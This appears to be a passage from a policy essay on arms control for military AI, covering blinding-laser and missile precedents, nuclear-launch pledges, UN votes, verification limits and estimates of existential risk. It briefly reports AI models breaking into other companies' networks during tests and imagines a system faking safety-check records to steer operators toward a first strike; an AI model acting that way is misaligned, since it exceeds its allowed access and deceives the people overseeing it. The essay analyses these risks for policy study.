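Maas also argues that organised groups of experts, which political scientists call epistemic communities, can help bring about arms control. In the 1960s American scientists and strategists came to believe that missile defences would make nuclear war more likely, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. They argued this to their own government, and to Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences, a series of meetings on nuclear weapons. In 1972 the two governments agreed to limit missile defences. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to play a similar part, and take Pugwash as a model.

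Maas also expects many military uses of AI to suffer "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen eventually in complex systems where one fault quickly causes another. He concludes that assurances of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate. This supports limiting military AI, but it isn't evidence that states will accept limits.

McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, reports that some experts find nuclear comparisons useful for understanding competition in AI, while others think they distract from what is new about it. Maas accepts that there are key differences. The nuclear record shows that rivals can agree to limit an important weapon, but those rivals were limiting objects they could count.

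### Blinding lasers and ballistic missiles

In a later article, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Scharre and Lamberth explain why some limits succeed. States weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which includes cruelty to soldiers, harm to civilians and danger to international stability. A limit must also be feasible, which depends partly on whether states can say clearly what they are giving up.

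In October 1995, states agreed to ban lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. China was already offering one for sale that year, and the American army had been developing its own until the Pentagon cancelled the project that autumn. The ban has no inspections, but states gave up little by accepting it. No army depended on these weapons, since soldiers could usually shoot anyone they could blind with a laser. Armies also kept the lasers they valued, such as those that measure distance or guide bombs.

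Ballistic missiles were too valuable to give up, because nuclear deterrence largely depends on them, but the great powers still agreed to limit them. From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union capped their long-range launchers, which satellites could count, and in 1987 they agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

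| Weapon or use | Military value | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Low | The weapon, if an army fields it |
| Ballistic missiles | High | Most launchers |
| AI that decides to launch nuclear weapons | Low for most states | Almost nothing |
| Autonomous drones | High | The drone, but not its software |
| AI for intelligence and planning | High | Almost nothing |

Handing the launch decision to AI resembles using blinding lasers, because few governments want to do it, the idea alarms nearly everyone and the rule against it is easy to state. Drones and intelligence software are as attractive as missiles but much harder to count. Some narrower bans might still work. For example, few armies need drone swarms that pick out civilians by ethnic group, so they would give up little by accepting a ban on them.

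### Promises about nuclear launch

On 16 November 2024, the United States and China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement is a political promise, so either government could abandon it without breaking the law. It does not define human control or provide for inspections. France and Britain have made a wider promise to keep humans in control of and involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear weapons, which covers the information a leader receives as well as the final order.

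Both promises appear in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution that Mexico proposed. The assembly used it to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, and to urge nuclear states to publish policies ruling out autonomous launch decisions. The resolution passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

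None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. Argentina and Burundi had also voted against it in committee the month before, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

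Three of the states that voted no had already made a similar promise of their own. One likely reason for their votes is that the resolution covers whole command systems, including parts where armed forces want to use AI. It also calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, a position nuclear states seldom endorse. The United States had a broader objection to UN action on military AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the US delegation described another resolution, on military AI in general, as a step towards "a global governance regime". The United States had supported a similar text in 2024, but in 2025 it joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in opposing the new one, which passed in committee by 166 votes to 5.

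The nuclear resolution uses the word "demands" but is not legally binding. Mexico's foreign minister was still promoting the initiative in November 2026, according to *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (Luna, 2026). On 4 December the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons also called for human control over them. No nuclear power attended their meeting (Periódico Zócalo, *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*, 2026).

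### Talks on autonomous weapons

Most governments say they want rules on autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on them by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations*, 2024). A year later a similar text passed in committee by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). Support fell less than these totals suggest, because 15 fewer states took part in the committee vote.

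The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting work on a binding agreement. Before the convention's review conference that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. The conference instead reached a non-binding agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

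The convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. That rule explains part of the failure, but states adopted the ban on blinding lasers under the same convention and rule. The difference is that no great power wanted those lasers very much, whereas the United States and Russia are both investing heavily in autonomous weapons.

The majority could write a treaty without the great powers, as other groups of states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since withdrawn from the mine treaty because Russia's invasion of Ukraine made them fear an attack. Such a treaty might make autonomous weapons less respectable, but it would do little to slow the rivals whose competition matters most to the risk of a global catastrophe.

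Informal talks have had similar trouble. In June 2026 the UN held its first meeting devoted to AI across the whole military domain. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the United States did not attend and Russia opposed any binding measure. Participants largely agreed only that more talks would be useful.

### Washington, Beijing and Moscow

American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in May 2026, though this is only an early step towards agreeing on limits. Kritski and Almeida wrote in July that the two countries still faced "shared risks without shared rules". The talks matter because an agreement without either country would do little to slow the race, and because officials who know each other can clear up an accident faster.

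New START, the last treaty that capped US and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed each to inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, warns in the association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that both arsenals could now grow for the first time in decades.

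| Measure | Who stayed out | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US–Chinese statement on nuclear launch (2024) | It covers only two states | Political promise |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command (2025) | All nine nuclear-armed states opposed it or abstained | Not binding |
| Decision on autonomous weapons (2026) | Nobody blocked it | Talks until 2028, no binding rules |
| New START | It covered only the United States and Russia | Expired |

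No treaty in force specifically limits military AI, although the laws of war apply to AI weapons as they do to any others. New START is a discouraging precedent because it lapsed when relations broke down, even though inspectors knew how to count missiles. But New START and the treaties before it restrained two hostile powers for most of half a century, so an agreement can be useful without being permanent.

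### What inspectors could check

Inspectors can check compliance with missile limits by taking physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20, which the 1987 treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The two looked alike from outside but carried different warheads, so inspectors used a neutron detector to tell them apart. Both governments could accept the result because it relied on physics rather than trust.

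Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable test for AI. No existing method can establish whether an advanced model's choices in a crisis would lead to catastrophic escalation. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have not produced evidence that all experts would accept. Even a test that no model could game would cover only the copy the inspector saw, and the owner could replace it an hour later. The same problem affects drones, since a software update can turn a remotely controlled aircraft into an autonomous weapon without changing its appearance.

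Computing power is easier to measure, so Fujimoto and Benz suggest that states use tamper-resistant equipment to monitor the computing used for military AI. They would monitor only military systems, to avoid burdening civilian research. The monitoring would work only if more computing reliably made military AI more dangerous, and they say researchers still need to test that hypothesis.

The restriction to military systems also leaves a large gap. The commercial models that the Pentagon is hurrying to adopt would have used no military computing in their training, and a drone that recognises people needs very little computing. Monitoring would therefore work much better for an agreement on the largest AI projects, including civilian ones, than for an agreement on autonomous weapons.

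The Biological Weapons Convention is the main precedent for doubting that rivals can agree to limit military AI. Fujimoto and Benz explain that decades of negotiation have produced no formal system for verifying it, because companies as well as governments do the research, the skills have spread around the world, and most of the work has peaceful uses. These obstacles also apply to AI, and software is harder to find than a laboratory. Fujimoto and Benz reply that the obstacles make the risks of military AI more urgent, which may be true but does not make a treaty easier to verify.

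States could start with confidence-building measures, which need less verification because they reduce the risk of war through openness and cooperation rather than limits on weapons. In 1972, for example, the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters at sea. Similar rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft would be useful, because a government whose drone attacked by mistake might be unable to explain why, which would make its apology hard to believe. Fujimoto and Benz want states to set up ways of communicating about such failures before deploying autonomous weapons.

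### When the human depends on the machine

A promise of human control may offer little protection if the human sees only what AI has selected and interpreted. According to Kimball's speech, the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission and helped it analyse large amounts of data. A president could therefore keep the promise and still act on a false warning that no person had checked. Fujimoto and Benz imagine a worse case, in which a system shows its operators a perfect record of safety checks while steering them towards a first strike.

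One reply is that even a narrow promise excludes the most dangerous arrangement, in which missiles launch without a human decision. Keeping a person in charge also preserves the chance that someone will doubt the machine, as Petrov did. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country might, out of self-interest, insist on human control of its enemy's weapons, because it would fear an enemy's autonomous system even more than an enemy's officers.

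This reply shows that the promise has some value, but it does not answer the objection, which concerns AI that advises people. A better answer is to widen the promise. The British and French wording already covers the actions that inform a decision, and states could make it more concrete by agreeing never to launch on a warning unless people had confirmed it through a separate source that did not rely on AI. It would be almost impossible to check compliance with such a rule, but states would give up little by keeping it, because a government gains nothing from being deceived by its own warning system. The main temptation to break it would come in a crisis, when confirming a warning might take minutes that leaders thought they did not have.

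## How large the added risk is, and whether to call it existential

How much a limit on military AI is worth depends on how much danger the AI adds. If the danger comes through a great-power war, a rough estimate needs three numbers:

added risk = extra chance of war × chance that the war becomes global × chance that a global war ends in extinction or permanent collapse

Suppose military AI raises the chance of a great-power war this century by 2 percentage points, from 20% to 22%. Half of such wars become global, and one global war in twenty ends in extinction or permanent collapse. Then:

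0.02 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

These inputs are invented, and a tenfold error in any of them makes the answer wrong by a factor of ten.

| Change to one input | Added risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 2,000 |
| AI adds 20 percentage points to the chance of war | 1 in 200 |
| AI adds 0.2 percentage points | 1 in 20,000 |
| One war in twenty becomes global | 1 in 20,000 |
| One global war in two ends in extinction or permanent collapse | 1 in 200 |
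| One global war in 200 does | 1 in 20,000 |

Errors can also compound. If all three inputs were ten times lower, the added risk would be 1 in 2 million.

The formula counts only wars that would not have happened without AI, but AI could also make other wars worse. If it also raised the share of wars that become global from 50% to 60%, total risk would rise from 0.5% to 0.66%. The added risk would be about 1 in 625, more than three times the first answer. If military AI instead improved warning systems and cut the chance of war by one percentage point, it would reduce existential risk by 1 in 4,000. The formula also leaves out a loss of control that happens without a war.

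### Published estimates

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put total existential risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He guessed that great-power war accounts for about a tenth of that, or about 1 in 60, but he put the existential risk from nuclear war at only 1 in 1,000. On his numbers, hostility between great powers adds to existential risk mostly through dangers other than nuclear war. His largest estimates were for AI with the wrong goals (1 in 10) and engineered pandemics (1 in 30). All of these are personal judgements, and Ord says each could easily be three times too high or too low.

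Other estimates pool the opinions of many people. In 2022, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of a third world war before 2050 at roughly one in five. In 2019, Luisa Rodriguez combined historical evidence with expert surveys and forecasts to estimate a 0.38% chance per year of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of an exchange by 2100 would be about one in four.

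The Forecasting Research Institute has asked more detailed questions. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events) debated threats to humanity for several months. It published a separate study of nuclear risk in 2024. The table gives the median answers from both, with the 2024 study in the top row.

| Event | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts |
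|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045 | 1% | 5% |
| A nuclear catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 4% | 8% |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Dividing the bottom row by the one above it gives a rough estimate of the chance that a nuclear catastrophe would end in extinction. The result is about 1 in 54 for the superforecasters and 1 in 15 for the experts, so the invented figure of 1 in 20 is not far-fetched. These estimates exclude a permanent collapse with survivors, and including it would raise them.

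None of these forecasts isolates the part due to AI, but they help show how much risk a given effect would add. If AI raised the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by a tenth, it would add about 1 in 13,500 to the risk of extinction on the superforecasters' numbers and 1 in 1,800 on the experts'. If it doubled the chance, the added risks would be 1 in 1,350 and 1 in 180. Nobody has good grounds for choosing between these assumptions.

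In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed 75 researchers in AI safety and governance. They asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how it had probably happened. One option was a war that AI had made worse. The researchers disagreed widely about which route was most likely. Because the survey assumed a catastrophe, it doesn't show how much AI raises the chance of one.

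### Why history cannot settle the numbers

Estimates of pandemic risk can start from past pandemics, but researchers estimating the risk of nuclear war must "understand an event that never happened", a phrase Maas and colleagues quote. The bombings of 1945 are a poor guide because only one country had the bomb, and it had very few. Researchers therefore combine the record of accidents and close calls with expert judgement. Maas and colleagues call the results imperfect and extremely uncertain, since they depend on strategy, the choice of targets and complicated systems of people and machines.

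The 81 years without a nuclear attack are limited evidence about the annual risk of nuclear war. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year since 1945, there would still have been a 44% chance of avoiding one for the whole period. At 0.1% a year, the chance would have been 92%. The record is fairly consistent with both rates, although they differ tenfold. Humanity's survival so far is even less useful for estimating the risk of extinction, because nobody would be alive to study the record if humans had gone extinct.

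AI's own effect is even harder to measure. Distinguishing a 30% chance of nuclear war per century from a 32% chance by counting wars would take well over 100,000 years of records, and conditions would change in that time. Maas and colleagues list factors that affect how dangerous AI is around nuclear weapons, including how quickly a country's forces can fire, how old its command systems are, how hastily it adopts AI and whether it talks to its rivals. New START lapsed within three years of their chapter's publication, so even a good estimate from 2023 would need revising.

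Forecasts of extinction can never be scored against a record of outcomes, but forecasters can at least learn from smaller questions. In 2022, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on where to donate, cited a Metaculus forecast about whether an autonomous weapon would carry out an assassination by 2025. According to the charity's *What happens when war gets automated?*, the question resolved "no" in January 2025. One result proves little about a forecaster, but a few hundred would show who tends to exaggerate.

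### Why a small risk might deserve a large name

The main argument for calling military AI an existential risk is that the stakes justify attention even at a low probability. If all of the 1 in 2,000 were a risk of extinction, the expected loss would be 8 billion × 0.0005, or 4 million lives. Governments work hard to prevent disasters that kill far fewer people.

However, the same inputs give a larger expected death toll for the wars that humanity survives. The extra chance of a global war was 1%, and 95% of those wars would not end in extinction. If each killed a billion people, the expected loss would be 9.5 million lives. A reader who counts only people alive today should therefore worry more about catastrophes that humanity survives than about extinction, and the existential label matters little to them. It matters a great deal to someone who thinks, as Parfit did, that the loss of all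 future generations would be the worst part of extinction. Maas and colleagues write that for many common moral intuitions, it may hardly matter whether nuclear war is technically an existential risk.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley made the related argument in 2023 that standard cost-benefit analysis, applied only to people alive now, already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. If they are right, a campaigner can ask a finance ministry for money without first persuading it about how much people who may live in a million years matter morally.

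The other argument for the label is that states neglect harms that fall on all humanity. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so a policy that prevented a worldwide disaster would save about 24 foreigners for every American. A government that mostly counts its own citizens will spend less on such a policy than people worldwide would want, and each government may hope that another will pay. Calling the danger existential could help to correct this by presenting it as a danger to everyone.

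Self-interest is stronger here than the argument suggests, because extinction would kill every American too. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles mainly to protect themselves. But there is evidence of neglect among researchers and donors. The charity Founders Pledge observes in the summary of its 2022 *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* that the largest organisations working on autonomous weapons concentrate on humanitarian harm. Few people study the effects on nuclear stability or the tendency to over-trust machines, and this work gets even less funding. Founders Pledge has an interest in finding neglected causes, but others have noticed the same gap. Dubber and Lazar think that both AI safety researchers and military ethicists have underestimated AI cyber weapons, and complain that the safety researchers describe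 loss of control in vague and theoretical terms.

If a probability of 1 in 2,000 is enough to call a risk existential, and nobody can tell 1 in 2,000 from 1 in 200,000, then the label could apply to nearly any technology that armies use. Ord saw this danger in the idea of a risk factor. The argument from high stakes therefore depends on evidence that the probability is not tiny.

### Spare parts and present victims

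Most military AI does not appear to be a threat to humanity, and calling all of it an existential risk would group software that orders spare parts with software that advises on a nuclear launch.

The simplest approach is to apply the label to particular uses. That works for a system in a missile-warning centre, but it is not always obvious beforehand which uses warrant the label. The chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo in 2026, for example, was doing routine intelligence work. Buyers also sometimes present the technology as more than office equipment. In January, Pete Hegseth told SpaceX employees that embracing AI would make the American military "more lethal" (The Intercept, 2026).

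A more serious objection is that talk of extinction draws attention from people whom military AI is harming now. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that people who present the future as a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption are asking the public to ignore "AI war machines" while technology executives grow rich. Founders Pledge describes how the Israeli military has already used AI to find and strike targets in Gaza hundreds of times faster than before. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender make a similar case in The Guardian. According to Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026), they think policymakers pay too much attention to a hypothetical superintelligence and too little to unreliable AI in settings where mistakes have serious consequences.

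Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this objection in experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential threats from AI became more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence against the idea that worry about one risk displaces worry about another. Hoes and Gilardi did not study how newspapers divide their limited space or how legislators divide their limited time. Attention to civilian deaths also has strong advocates, who have dominated the campaign against autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

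### The danger at the Pentagon

Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, directs the complaint at the fear of rogue AI. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. Many people in the industry took this as a sign that computers might develop bad intentions. Biddle instead compares the incidents to a demonstration in which someone launches a guided missile and it veers off course. He considers accounts of how a language model might kill everyone vague, whether they involve a new bioweapon or thousands of AI agents attacking infrastructure at once.

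Lillis and Cohen had revealed the false report about the Chinese ship ten days earlier. It was a much more concrete danger, and it arose while a person was using the AI as intended. Biddle thinks the incident should have shocked people who fear human extinction, and that hardly anyone has asked whether the Pentagon's AI could end humanity.

Maas and colleagues, who work in the field Biddle criticises, support him on this point. They wrote in 2023 that research on global catastrophic risk had paid relatively little attention to military uses of AI and concentrated on advanced systems developed outside the armed forces. Biddle is less convincing when he says that the incident could have led to human extinction. Suppose the boarding had gone ahead, with a one in a thousand chance of causing a nuclear war, which is a generous estimate, and that such a war had a one in twenty chance of ending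 humanity. The risk of extinction would have been 1 in 20,000. That is far too high a risk to run because of one analyst's shortcut, but it does not make the other scenarios imaginary by comparison.

The two fears are also compatible, since in both, people give power to a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. A military that trusts a chatbot's account of a ship's cargo will not be good at noticing when a more capable system deliberately misleads it. Biddle's argument is best understood as a reason to extend existential concern to the armed forces, and it gives no reason to stop worrying about loss of control.

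Some critics of existential-risk research are more convinced of the danger than the researchers are. The philosopher Émile Torres and Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a family of futurist ideas, including longtermism, that they think drives the race to build AGI. Torres (2026), in *AI Almost Started World War III with China*, argues that even a "safe" superintelligence would most likely cause our species' extinction, and wants to shut down the AI companies. This disagreement is about who should be trusted with the future, so probability estimates will not settle it.

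### Whether the label feeds the race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race could start one. Existential language might have the same effect. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by the US Marine Corps University, urges military leaders to see competition over AGI as "an existential contest for the future of human civilization". An officer who believed that would struggle to justify a delay for testing. Companies have also used grand language for their own purposes. According to Transformer, a 2017 sponsored article by the defence contractor Booz Allen and a Washington think tank described the United States as "at the precipice" of a technological contest at least as important as the space race.

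The effect of calling a risk existential depends on which outcome the word describes. In the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, teams cut their precautions when they consider a rival's victory nearly as bad as a disaster. Calling a rival's victory existential makes it seem closer to a disaster, and so makes the race more dangerous. Applying the word to the shared disaster instead should make teams more careful. In 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and two years later they signed a treaty to scrap a whole class of missiles. Fear of a common catastrophe was only one reason for the treaty, but it did not prevent an agreement.

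However, speakers cannot control how others use the word. A general who is warned that superintelligence could kill everyone also learns that it would be very powerful. Hegseth's AI strategy shows how an official can hear about the danger and conclude that delay is worse. Researchers who use the label can reduce this problem by stating which event they mean and who would suffer.

Calling the risk existential may also make a political choice look inevitable. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology leaders for presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. EFF, a digital rights group, makes the same objection about weapons, arguing that "we could just not" give AI control over escalation and military response.

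Calculating the added risk means comparing a world with military AI to a world without it, which assumes that EFF is right that adoption is not inevitable. Maas and colleagues agree, and point out that states have held back radiological weapons, methods of altering the environment and blinding lasers. But the "we" in EFF's sentence includes governments that decide separately. A government can keep AI out of its own launch decisions, but it cannot make that choice for the rival it fears will adopt it.

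### Contributor or multiplier

Maas and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that military AI adds to global catastrophic risk mainly through nuclear weapons. In *AI in military decision-making* (2025), Denise Garcia, a political scientist who serves on an international commission on military AI, likewise calls the use of AI in nuclear command the most serious long-term risk.

Founders Pledge describes autonomous weapons as a "threat multiplier" that could make great-power war, nuclear war and disasters with AGI more likely. They could do this in mostly familiar ways, such as through military competition damaging long-term work on AI safety. Founders Pledge says that in the worst cases, these risks could lead to extinction or an unrecoverable loss of humanity's potential.

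The two accounts agree about nuclear weapons and differ mainly in scope, but that difference greatly changes the estimated risk. Suppose military AI makes each danger a tenth more likely. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, so the added risk would be 1 in 10,000. He puts the risk from AI with the wrong goals at 1 in 10, so the added risk would be 1 in 100. Someone who includes AGI could therefore get an answer about a hundred times larger than someone who leaves it out, even if they agree about nuclear war. Maas and colleagues leave it out, though they warn that AGI could be especially dangerous in military hands.

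The link to AGI is also the part of the multiplier account with the least evidence. Private companies are building the most advanced models largely for commercial reasons, and they would feel pressure to hurry even if armies bought no drones. Military demand could add to that pressure, but the estimate of a tenth is only a guess.

The accounts also disagree about whether drones could kill more cheaply than nuclear weapons. Founders Pledge agrees with Aguirre, against Maas and colleagues, that they could, and estimates that Ukraine's drones can now kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000. It also cites a Metaculus forecast of a 75% chance that autonomous weapons will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. Killing on that scale would be a terrible new kind of crime, but it would fall short of the CSER chapter's threshold by a factor of up to 20,000.

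In practice, both accounts favour work on nuclear stability. Founders Pledge thinks donors should support research and confidence-building measures among the few states most likely to use these weapons, because it considers a legally binding ban harder to achieve. It helped pay for unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese before the two governments promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launch, a principle it says entered American law a few weeks later. It gives those talks some of the credit, which is plausible but hard for an outsider to check.

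The word "multiplier" describes well how the dangers affect one another. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) argues that AI risk emerges from interactions between capable tools and the institutions that use them, and does not belong to any single field. But the claim that a factor makes everything somewhat worse is hard to test. The nuclear claim is narrower, so evidence can count against it. If AI reduced false alarms over a decade and officers still checked alarms, that would be a reason to lower the estimate.

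Dubber and Lazar think a self-copying military agent could cause a catastrophe by itself, so they would find both words too weak for cyber weapons.
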